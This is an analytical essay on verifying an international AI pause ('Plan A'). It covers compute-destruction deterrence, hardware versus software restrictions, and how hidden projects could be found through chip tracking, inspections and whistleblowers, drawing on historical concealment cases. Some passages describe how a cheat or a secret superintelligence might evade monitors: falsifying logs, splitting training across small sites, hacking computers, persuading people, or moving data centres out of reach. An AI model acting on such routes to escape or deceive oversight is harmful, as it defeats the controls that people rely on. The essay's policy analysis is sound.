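These results count against a unilateral pause, which few people propose. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most advocates of a pause want a mutual one, and that even Pause AI, the most extreme group it discusses, asks for a treaty that China would sign. The essay also estimates that ordinary safety laws would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

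Under Gan's assumptions, a verified mutual pause benefits both countries, since they run less risk of catastrophe and spend less on development while the balance of power between them stays the same. Racing is also a stable outcome, because neither country wants to be the only one to stop. The objection about secret cheating applies to a mutual pause with poor verification, in which one country may be pausing alone without knowing it.

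### The argument that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, and most of her argument does not depend on China. Safety researchers learn by trying their methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study and, in her view, produced theories that did little good and sometimes misled people.

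She also expected a pause to end with a sudden jump in AI progress. Most proposals at the time would have halted the training of stronger models while chips kept improving. Chip performance for a given price had historically doubled every two and a half years, and at that rate it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. That would leave a large compute overhang, and she thought sudden progress was much more dangerous than gradual progress. A careful government could lift the restrictions in stages, but she doubted that real governments would manage it.

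Her remaining worry was that research might move abroad. Illegal laboratories could rent computing power in other countries, and the researchers least concerned about safety could work remotely for countries that had not paused. Those countries would have strong reasons to invest while the others paused.

The first objection has less force against a plan like Plan A, which would give researchers much stronger systems than GPT-4 to work on, and expert-level ones during the later pause. The worry about displaced research applies mainly when some countries stay out. A critic told Belrose that she was attacking a temporary, partial pause that nobody had proposed. She answered that she doubted governments would achieve a global pause, and that she would oppose one even if they could, because the institutions needed to enforce it might lead to permanent tyranny. She put the chance of such tyranny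 at roughly 30 to 40% if the effort succeeded, and the chance of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%.

With those numbers, perfect inspections would not change her mind. Gan instead assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, a figure again taken from Plan A's designers, and uses 25% as a lower case. Someone who accepts either figure could support a pause even if there were a fair chance that the other side would cheat. Much of the apparent disagreement about detection is a disagreement about how dangerous AI would be without a pause.

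### What China would gain from a deal

Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China's position even if nobody cheated. In the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal, China has 8% and all other countries have 12%. By 2040 the United States has 35%, China 20% and the rest 45%. The American advantage over China falls from ten to one to less than two to one, and because companies publish their algorithms, China catches up on methods as well. If the deal then broke down and a race began, China would be much better placed to win it, and Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably put a single dictator in charge of the world.

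Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much the change in compute might matter. In its main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring a follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Compute of 20 against 35 is still unequal, but much closer to equal than 8 against 80.

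Under the plan, each country would keep its pre-deal quantity of chips in storage, safe from the other side's threat to destroy data centres. If both governments carried out that threat, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would return to about ten to one, although China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. If America cheated, China could therefore punish it only by giving up most of its own gains, and American leaders might doubt that China would do so.

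Davidson nevertheless calls the objection "far from decisive", because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. He would like to see versions that do more to preserve the present balance, though these might be harder to negotiate. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has reason to sign partly because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. A deal that held China to a tenth of America's compute would offer it less and leave it with more to gain from a hidden project.

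## The case for restricting hardware instead

Under Plan A, growth in compute would narrow America's lead, but it would also leave every party with far more chips if the deal failed. Some people who want a slowdown would therefore reverse the plan's priorities, limiting the supply of chips and letting companies keep improving their algorithms under supervision. Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case for this in the Forethought essay that compares unused chips and algorithms to dry tinder.

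### How fast things would move if the deal failed

Davidson starts from the Plan A team's own forecasts. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s and more slowly after that. He estimates that the stock reaches roughly 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040.

The team also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, so an explosion in 2033 would run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. By 2040 there would have been four steps, and multiplying four fives gives 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. If compute has grown by a factor C, the rule is

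speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C) ≈ C^0.7

The answer depends heavily on that exponent. Kokotajlo's rougher guess, that a hundredfold increase would make research ten times faster, implies an exponent of 0.5. The table applies both rules to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 chips.

| Year | Compute relative to 2030 | Duration if speed-up is C^0.7 | Duration if speed-up is C^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
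| 2033 | 100 times | about 2 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours | under 4 days |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally. If an experiment needs a week to show whether an idea works, more chips let researchers test more ideas in that week but don't produce results any sooner. To do a year's research in 14 hours, AI systems would have to find a way around nearly every such delay. Five weeks is easier to believe. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo similarly says that companies a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033.

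These figures cover only chips. The Consortium, the group of countries that runs the deal, would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would accumulate, and anyone could still read them. A government that broke the deal could start using all of them almost at once, and a hidden laboratory could use them while the deal was still in force.

Davidson also worries that many projects could attempt an explosion. More companies and countries would acquire enough compute and software during the 2030s, and any one of them might reach superintelligence within a week of starting in secret. A government that feared this would be tempted to start first.

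How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A's new data centres could make a fast one possible.

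*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the plan, questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger. The reviewer argues that the risk depends more on how well people understand alignment when the explosion starts, and that they would understand it better after several years of a deal. The reviewer also argues that people and AIs would have some influence over the pace, so an explosion would not automatically run at the highest possible speed. These points weaken Davidson's conclusion, but the problem remains because better knowledge is less useful when people have only two weeks to apply it.

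### Destroying the data centres

The Plan A team's main safeguard, "mutually assured compute destruction", resembles an earlier idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described this as a form of deterrence in which any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Plan A would make the sabotage easy in advance. Its kill switches would shut down American chips unless they regularly received an encrypted message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from America. The sites in Mongolia and Canada would be a safeguard in case somebody found a way around the messages. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an attacker might not have to fire on them, because the staff of an American site in Mongolia would probably wreck the chips if Chinese troops moved to seize it.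 A missile strike on data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could by contrast easily lead to a world war.

Host countries would have to agree to this. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one sceptic who couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially if the reason was that Canada was a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think getting consent would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work. Kokotajlo would find another country, and he thinks Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might welcome the influence.

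Davidson doubts that governments would notice a violation fast enough, be able to destroy the chips fast enough, or choose to destroy them.

Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors who need days to notice it are too slow. Even if they caught it halfway through, the cheat could copy its model weights and new algorithms to safety before the strike and begin rebuilding with a head start. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring. He proposes that developers everywhere build AIs that refuse such work, though he admits that people strengthening the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

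Kokotajlo relies on total research transparency here. Data centres would publish logs of their research as it happened, and competitors and foreign governments would read them. With monthly audits, a company could do what it liked between visits. But the logs help only if they are accurate, and a determined cheat would try to falsify them. People who doubt that inspectors can find a hidden laboratory therefore have some reason to doubt this safeguard too, although watching a known building is easier than finding a hidden one.

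Destruction might also take too long. A country that cheated could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military well away from its own data centres. He sees no such remedy once a third power catches up. If Europe had the most advanced AI, some of its data centres would be within American reach and some within Chinese reach. America could not stop Europe without China's help, and it could not stop China and Europe if they started an intelligence explosion together.

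Davidson's greatest doubt is whether countries would be willing to punish a cheat. Nuclear deterrence works because America knows that Russia would retaliate against a nuclear attack. With data centres, fear of retaliation would discourage the country that is supposed to punish the cheat. If America broke the deal, a Chinese strike would certainly and immediately harm China's own citizens and companies, and would not help China win, because America would already have pulled ahead. Whether China acted would depend on how strongly its leaders still believed that a fast explosion would be a catastrophe, and such beliefs can fade as presidents and public opinion change. Davidson also notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

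Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and says this is deliberate. If governments could destroy data centres cheaply, they might threaten to do so over a tariff. If destroying them were expensive, governments would do it only to prevent something worse, and would settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

He also concedes that the threat could fail. In his example, a new president favours AI, and American companies say they now see a safe path to superintelligence because of recent progress in alignment. Other governments are not convinced, but they think things will probably be fine, so they do not destroy their economies over it, and America goes ahead. Kokotajlo considers this much better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to study the problem and the risk would, by assumption, look fairly low.

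This is a fair defence of having some deal, but it doesn't answer Davidson's argument for a different one. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The threat of destruction doesn't protect against a danger that everyone has underestimated, and the extra chips would leave less time to correct the mistake.

### Starting with software

Davidson proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the ban failed, countries would still have to build the chips before they could have an explosion as fast as the one he fears under Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be "very happy" with a version of the plan along these lines.

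Davidson is unsure which approach is safer in the long run. His argument for starting with software is about option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. The better approach depends on several things that people may learn over the next few years:

- whether governments can destroy data centres quickly and reliably
- whether they can get rid of hidden projects completely
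- whether companies can develop software that hidden projects cannot use
- whether people will let AI systems order the destruction

If governments let software advance first and then find, for example, that they can't be confident that neuralese models are aligned, they can allow more chips, though building them will take a while. If they let hardware advance first and find that they can't catch cheats fast enough, they will have to demolish data centres and factories that have become extremely valuable, which Davidson thinks people would be very reluctant to do.

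Kokotajlo also appeals to reversibility but reaches the opposite conclusion, because people cannot "uninvent" an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. If companies are free to develop new kinds of AI, their systems become permanently more capable, and it is harder to stop if those systems begin improving themselves. He also suspects that much of the danger comes from new designs, which could make existing safety methods useless, and that building larger versions of today's models would be only slightly riskier than using the present ones. And without new data centres, a safety method that needed ten times as much compute would slow everyone down tenfold.

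Both have a point, because it is physically harder to undo an algorithm but politically harder to undo a large chip industry. But Davidson overlooks a drawback that matters a great deal to anyone pessimistic about detection. Suppose governments start by restricting software and discover after five years that they cannot find hidden projects. They can then switch to restricting hardware, but the hidden projects will keep every method that leaked in the meantime.

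Under this approach, regulators would also have the difficult job of deciding which software improvements to allow and how quickly. A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought thought this made the approach significantly worse than allowing growth through hardware. The reader argued that software progress is less predictable, and that someone might invent an AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. The reader also doubted that the US and Chinese governments could agree on which research was acceptable, and expected the louder president to win the dispute.

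### Limiting the supply of chips

One way to ease the regulators' task is to restrict the supply of chips so heavily that algorithmic progress slows substantially without much further control. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion, who helped produce Plan A and works at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, calls this version "Plan A*". The participant thinks it could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Someone who replied ranked it among about five plans that can compete with the scenario's version of Plan A.

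The mechanism is plausible because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the value of many improvements becomes clear only in large training runs. However, the estimate of 15 to 30 years is a personal judgement offered without a calculation. It would be much too high if the next important advance came from small experiments.

The critic who wanted secrecy for AI research also favoured scarce chips, because a shortage would hold back the large companies. The critic trusted those companies much less than a few independent researchers and groups such as MIRI, whose work needs almost no compute and would be unharmed.

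Restrictions on chips do not directly forbid anyone from building a dangerous system. Leahy and Alfour raise this objection to a ban on new data centres in the United States in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, and would prohibit superintelligence itself. The objection also applies to a worldwide limit. If algorithms keep improving, the chips that already exist may one day be enough to build such a system, so a limit on hardware gains time but cannot work indefinitely.

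### Dismantling chip production

Another participant in the discussion asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A shouldn't go further and dismantle the chip industry. They would destroy many of the existing AI chips and the factories that make them, along with the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment for building those machines. They would also break up the teams who know how to do the work. The participant estimated that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. If the agreement failed, diplomats would have that long to revive it.

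The AI researcher David Krueger had already made a similar proposal in April, in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026). He argues that dismantling the supply chain is feasible because it depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and no single employee knows how the whole process works. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's best manufacturer is further back.

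Krueger would have governments buy out the companies and pay people well above the market price to hand in missing chips. Governments might have to monitor former industry employees, but he thinks they could avoid mass surveillance. He also warns that the policy becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because chips and the knowledge of how to make them will spread.

The financial loss from dismantling is hard to estimate. One participant first guessed that it would be at most twice the stock market crash under Plan A. Another replied that delaying explosive growth by a century seemed more than twice as bad as delaying it by a decade. The first accepted this but noted that investors might also expect Plan A's initial halt to become permanent. The first participant therefore estimated that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30 to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling.

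### Hidden chips when other chips are scarce

Under all these proposals, the open projects would have less of an advantage over a hidden project than they would under Plan A, which is an important weakness.

Suppose that open projects have 99 times as much compute as a hidden one, that every new method leaks at once, and that better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability threefold each year. The hidden project could then reach any given capability log₃ 99 years, or a little over four, after the open projects could. If governments destroyed 90% of the open chips, the delay would fall to about two years. If they destroyed 99%, the two sides would have about equal compute and there would be no delay. Under Plan A, the stock of open chips would grow a hundredfold by 2033, and the delay would be more than eight years.

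The calculation treats all the open projects as one and assumes that leaks are instant, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Scarce chips would probably also slow the discovery of new methods, which would lengthen all of these delays. Even so, a hidden stock of chips could be decisive if few others remained. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032, which is 50,000 times as many as a hidden stock of 100,000. If governments had dismantled almost everything else, the same 100,000 might be the largest AI cluster in the world. One of Plan A's authors raised this objection to dismantling, but still thought the proposal might be at least as good as Plan A.

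The participant who proposed dismantling gave two replies that would hold even if nobody found the project. One was that AI chips probably wear out after about five years of use. With no factories to supply replacements, a project that started with 100,000 chips in 2030 might have few working ones left by 2035, halfway through the decade of secret research that the objection assumes. A state could keep some chips switched off as spares, but they would add nothing to the research until it turned them on.

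This is the best argument for restricting hardware if hidden projects are hard to detect, because a hidden laboratory would lose computing capacity over time. But the argument depends on closing the chip factories. Under a milder limit, some production would continue, and a state might divert replacement chips from it. Under Plan A, new chips would be so plentiful that diverting a very small share could keep a secret site running.

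The other reply was that a hidden AI would still need physical power. It would usually get this by building robots, using them to build better robots and more chips, and eventually producing an army of drones. In a world without much advanced computing or robotics, other countries would probably notice and bomb the project. The participant thought Plan A was more exposed, because a secret AI smarter than any other could find a way to move a few percent of the world's enormous data centres out of easy bombing range and then use a robot economy that already existed.

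This is less reassuring if a superintelligence could do a lot without industry. The participant admitted that one able to build invincible nanobots in a basement would be a disaster under any plan. A less extreme system might still gain a lot of power before anyone saw a new factory, by breaking into ordinary computers or by persuading and paying people to act for it.

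## How likely is a hidden project to be found?

The chance of finding a hidden project depends on how other governments look for it and how long they keep looking.

### Following the chips

Chip factories are the easiest place to start monitoring because there are few of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories needed to produce AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it until its owner destroys it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares such rules with US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and pharmacies must register and accept inspections.

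Inspectors could check the location and owner of random samples of chips instead of every chip, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. If 1% of the chips on a country's list were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Sampling cannot find chips that were never on the list, and companies will already have bought millions before any agreement begins. Inspectors would have to trace those chips through sales records, which may show only the first buyer. For example, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The records did not show where the roughly 50,000 missing processors had gone.

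Knowing who bought the chips may not be enough to find a hidden project either. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined purchases by Chinese universities in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). It notes that one of them had been a supplier to a research institute owned by a state shipbuilder that makes military equipment. American rules require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS finds that enforcement still has gaps.

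Chips could also help confirm their own location. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a method in which trusted servers at known locations send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The method works only if the chip's security can stop its owner from faking the reply, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand a determined government.

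### Inspections, power and satellites

Inspectors who visit a declared data centre can count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, considers such visits effective but expensive. Video inspections would cost less, but the owner could stage or fake the footage.

An undeclared data centre is a harder problem because inspectors first have to find it. Satellites can spot large buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity use can also reveal a site. But Scher and Thiergart calculate that a data centre with 5,000 H100 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most data centre electricity is used for things other than AI.

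A larger project would be easier to see. At the same rate, 500,000 H100s would need about 600 megawatts, the output of a sizeable power station. But the amount of work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so with chips five years newer, the same computing power would need only about 60 megawatts. Power use is therefore a good way to find a big project that uses old chips, but it becomes less useful as chips improve.

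For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to stronger methods. But they point out that a state that makes an unusual effort to hide a building may need specialist contractors and more accomplices, any of whom could reveal it.

A state could also divide its project among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies this as a weakness in the 16-chip limit of the institute's draft treaty, because many unregistered sites could work together over the internet on one training run. The draft already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network.

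A MIRI researcher built a simulator to estimate how well such a network could train a model, and the institute then added a limit on how much memory a site could have without registering. MIRI estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of cheating and requires a cheater to use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that a state could keep such an operation secret.

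That seems right for a network of that size. But the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and the conclusion about secrecy is an untested judgement. That conclusion also depends on MIRI's very low threshold. If an agreement exempted sites with thousands of chips, a cheat would need far fewer sites and technicians.

### People who might talk

Secrecy is difficult partly because AI development involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's list for GPT-4, 529 in Meta's for Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

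Even if each person is very unlikely to talk, a large group may not keep a secret for long. If each member of a project independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 26% a year for a project of 300 people and 5% for a project of 50. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the work of developing AI, so a future hidden project might need fewer people than today's laboratories. It would still need some people to lead it and maintain its buildings.

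An agreement could encourage whistleblowers by offering them rewards and protection. Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not easily stop employees from reporting a violation. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start early. But a state can make whistleblowing less likely by staffing a hidden project with a small number of loyal people and watching them closely.

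Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Better lie detectors, like those in Plan A's scenario, would make these interviews more effective. But Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence services can look for a hidden project without the suspected state's cooperation by recruiting spies, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute without help from the country they are watching. But a government may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source, and other countries may not take its word.

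Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are. Nobody has measured how often these methods would expose a hidden AI project, because there are no known cases.

### How much a state could divert

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could collect about 0.5% of the world's AI compute for a secret project, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 0.1% and 1.4%. This assumes that China starts collecting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. One of the plan's authors expects a similar figure for an American project but has studied that case less closely.

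These are amounts that China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American intelligence might well suspect a project that the estimate counts as undetected.

Astral Codex Ten's estimate that Plan A's inspectors would fail to trace 1.5% of chips does not necessarily contradict the 0.5% figure, because an untraced chip may not be part of a secret project. It could be broken, in storage, or held by a small company that kept poor records. The 1.5% figure is also just above the top of the AI Futures Project's range, so it is best understood as a cautious upper limit, which is how Astral Codex Ten uses it when describing a China that cheats as much as it can.

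It is also unclear what the 1.5% is a share of, because Astral Codex Ten applies it both to all existing chips and to China's alone. In the scenario, China has 8% of the world's AI compute before the deal, so 1.5% of China's compute would be 0.12% of the world's, close to the bottom of the range. To reach 0.5% of the world's compute, China would have to hide about 6% of its own.

The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the time the deal begins. The scenario itself gives the hidden project about 500,000, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million projected for the start of 2029. Plan A's writers had different intuitions about these numbers while drafting it and still consider them very uncertain. One of them thinks there is about a 20% chance that a hidden project would overtake the monitored ones or come close enough to force them to act.

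Small diversions would be harder to notice if the world's stock of chips grew. To miss no more than 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million, inspectors must count the stock to within 0.25%. If the stock grew a hundredfold, they would have to count it to within 0.0025%. The new chips should be easier to count because inspectors would have watched them since they left the factory, but with so many chips, even a very small error rate could hide a large project.

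### The evidence from smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the amount of smuggling since then suggests how well governments can track chips today. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, six times the share the AI Futures Project expects a secret project to obtain.

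Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, accounted for most of them. It then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for unreported smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

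They also estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, and they generally assumed that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After they added an allowance for chips that bypassed these sellers, their median estimate was about 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines the two methods and gives more weight to the reported cases.

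The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unreported. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted chips are reported, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Each reported chip could therefore represent anywhere from ten smuggled chips to little more than one. The assumption draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the study isn't independent evidence of how often governments detect chip smuggling. Earlier estimates by the think tank CNAS and the publication ChinaTalk are reasonably close, but they use some of the same data and methods.

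Because of smuggling, a list of existing chips compiled from sales records would contain large errors. A single check may not be enough to detect smuggling. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases includes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to make sure the equipment had been installed properly.

But a chip that has disappeared from American records is not necessarily hidden in China. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, and CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. Buyers might have put them in ordinary commercial data centres. Export controls don't give American inspectors the right to enter those buildings. A mutual agreement would, and it would also oblige the Chinese government to declare what was there. The government would also have something to lose if it were caught breaking the agreement, which it doesn't when a private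 company breaks an American law.

Smuggling could still help a government that had already decided to cheat, because the easiest chips to leave off a declaration are those that American records list in another country. If China left only 15% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents undeclared, it would be hiding about 100,000.

The export controls also give some reason to think a hidden project could be discovered later. Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because investigators who catch a regular smuggler can also uncover the earlier shipments. Similarly, inspectors might fail to stop chips from disappearing but learn about it a few years later from someone who helped.

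### Checks that governments have yet to build

Most research on verification is about activity inside known data centres. This research still matters for hidden projects, because a state that can secretly misuse its declared chips does not need to hide any.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules about data centres today but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately chose difficult assumptions, namely that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites. In their design, equipment in each data centre would record a kind of digital fingerprint of the work its chips did. A neutral data centre run jointly by both governments could then check the work against the rules without revealing it to either.

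Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate verification methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But the methods that depend on chips or attached devices will probably have weaknesses until engineers do much more work on them, so an agreement that began soon would have to rely mainly on the other three.

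Scher and Thiergart also say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, although physical inspections could often replace technology that isn't ready. Plan A allows one to two years for preparing its monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues assume five years for a full system, but they think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Plan A's timetable is therefore possible for a basic system, but optimistic for one that must resist a determined government.

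This work could become outdated if AI improves quickly. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods designed against human spies and hackers might fail against a state with 100,000 expert-level AIs. The inspectors would have such AIs too, but they could not quickly replace weak equipment already built into millions of chips.

### When better checks make agreement harder

More effective monitoring can also make governments less willing to accept it. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) gives an example from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the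 treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Inspections that reassure one side can expose the other's secrets. Records of how a data centre uses its chips might reveal when a laboratory is running important experiments or how much computing power the armed forces could call on in a crisis. AI makes it easier to infer these secrets from harmless-looking data, including data inspectors collected years earlier.

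Daley argues that fear of spying can create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand more inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

Hidden projects make the problem worse because, as Harack and colleagues explain, proving that something does not exist is much harder than proving that it does. A state can show inspectors a declared data centre without letting them see anything else. To prove that it has no secret one, it might have to open military bases and intelligence facilities all over the country. Harack and colleagues are exploring a partial solution in which military chips would be kept in sealed, monitored containers that inspectors could check without learning where the army kept them afterwards.

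Daley is writing about an agreement in which both countries keep developing AI and only warn each other about large training runs. Governments that had agreed to a pause because they feared a catastrophe might accept more intrusion. Even so, he gives a good reason not to assume that better sensors will lead to more detection, since governments have to agree to let inspectors use them. He also says that inspectors must discover a forbidden training run while there is still time to act. If they find it after the cheat has trained and copied the model, the discovery gives no advance warning.

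### Past cases of concealment

History provides some evidence of how long states can keep large weapons programmes secret. The dates below are approximate where the start of the work is disputed.

| Case | Secret work began | Others exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years |
| Iran's Natanz site | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years |
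| Iran's Fordow site | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years |
| Iraq's alleged weapons in 2003 | No active programme | Nothing to expose | Not applicable |

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most encouraging case for someone who wants to hide a project. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly began a huge expansion of the programme the next year. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not understand the size of the programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. By then it employed tens of thousands of people, far more than a hidden AI laboratory would need.

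However, the convention had no inspections. Harack and colleagues say this was partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security. The Soviet Union also made it very difficult for its citizens to leave or speak to foreigners.

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear materials that Iraq had declared, but it did not discover the secret work, even though some of it took place at the same complex. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when a defector described it and inspectors gained much wider access. The IAEA later developed stronger powers to look for undeclared activities.

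An Iranian exile group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after construction began. In September 2009, the American, British and French governments announced that they had found another at Fordow, where work began in about 2006. Both discoveries came before the sites were producing enriched uranium on a large scale. But Iran's enrichment programme dates from about 1985, so the programme itself stayed hidden much longer than either site.

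A government can also wrongly conclude that a hidden project exists. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned that November and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme by the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The mistake was corrected only after the invasion, when an American-led search team reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

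Iraq had made the error more likely by obstructing inspectors during the 1990s. Harack and colleagues attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose the organisations that protected his regime. Other governments could not easily tell whether he was hiding weapons or something else.

False alarms could be common under an AI agreement even if intelligence services did their job well. Suppose ten of 100 states were cheating, and the services caught 80% of the cheats but wrongly accused 10% of the honest states. They would raise eight correct alarms and nine false ones. A government that responded to every alarm by abandoning the agreement or bombing a data centre would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

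These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Uranium enrichment leaves traces that inspectors can detect in dust, while a training run leaves nothing comparable. But an AI project needs chips that only a few factories make, and an agreement would give inspectors more access than they had in the Soviet Union or in Iraq before 1991. The list also leaves out any programme that nobody has found, so it makes discovery look more likely than it is.

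### How the chance of detection accumulates

A hidden project has to escape discovery every year. If the yearly chance of finding it is q, and stays the same, the chance of finding it within t years is

1 − (1 − q)^t

The table shows how this adds up.

| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
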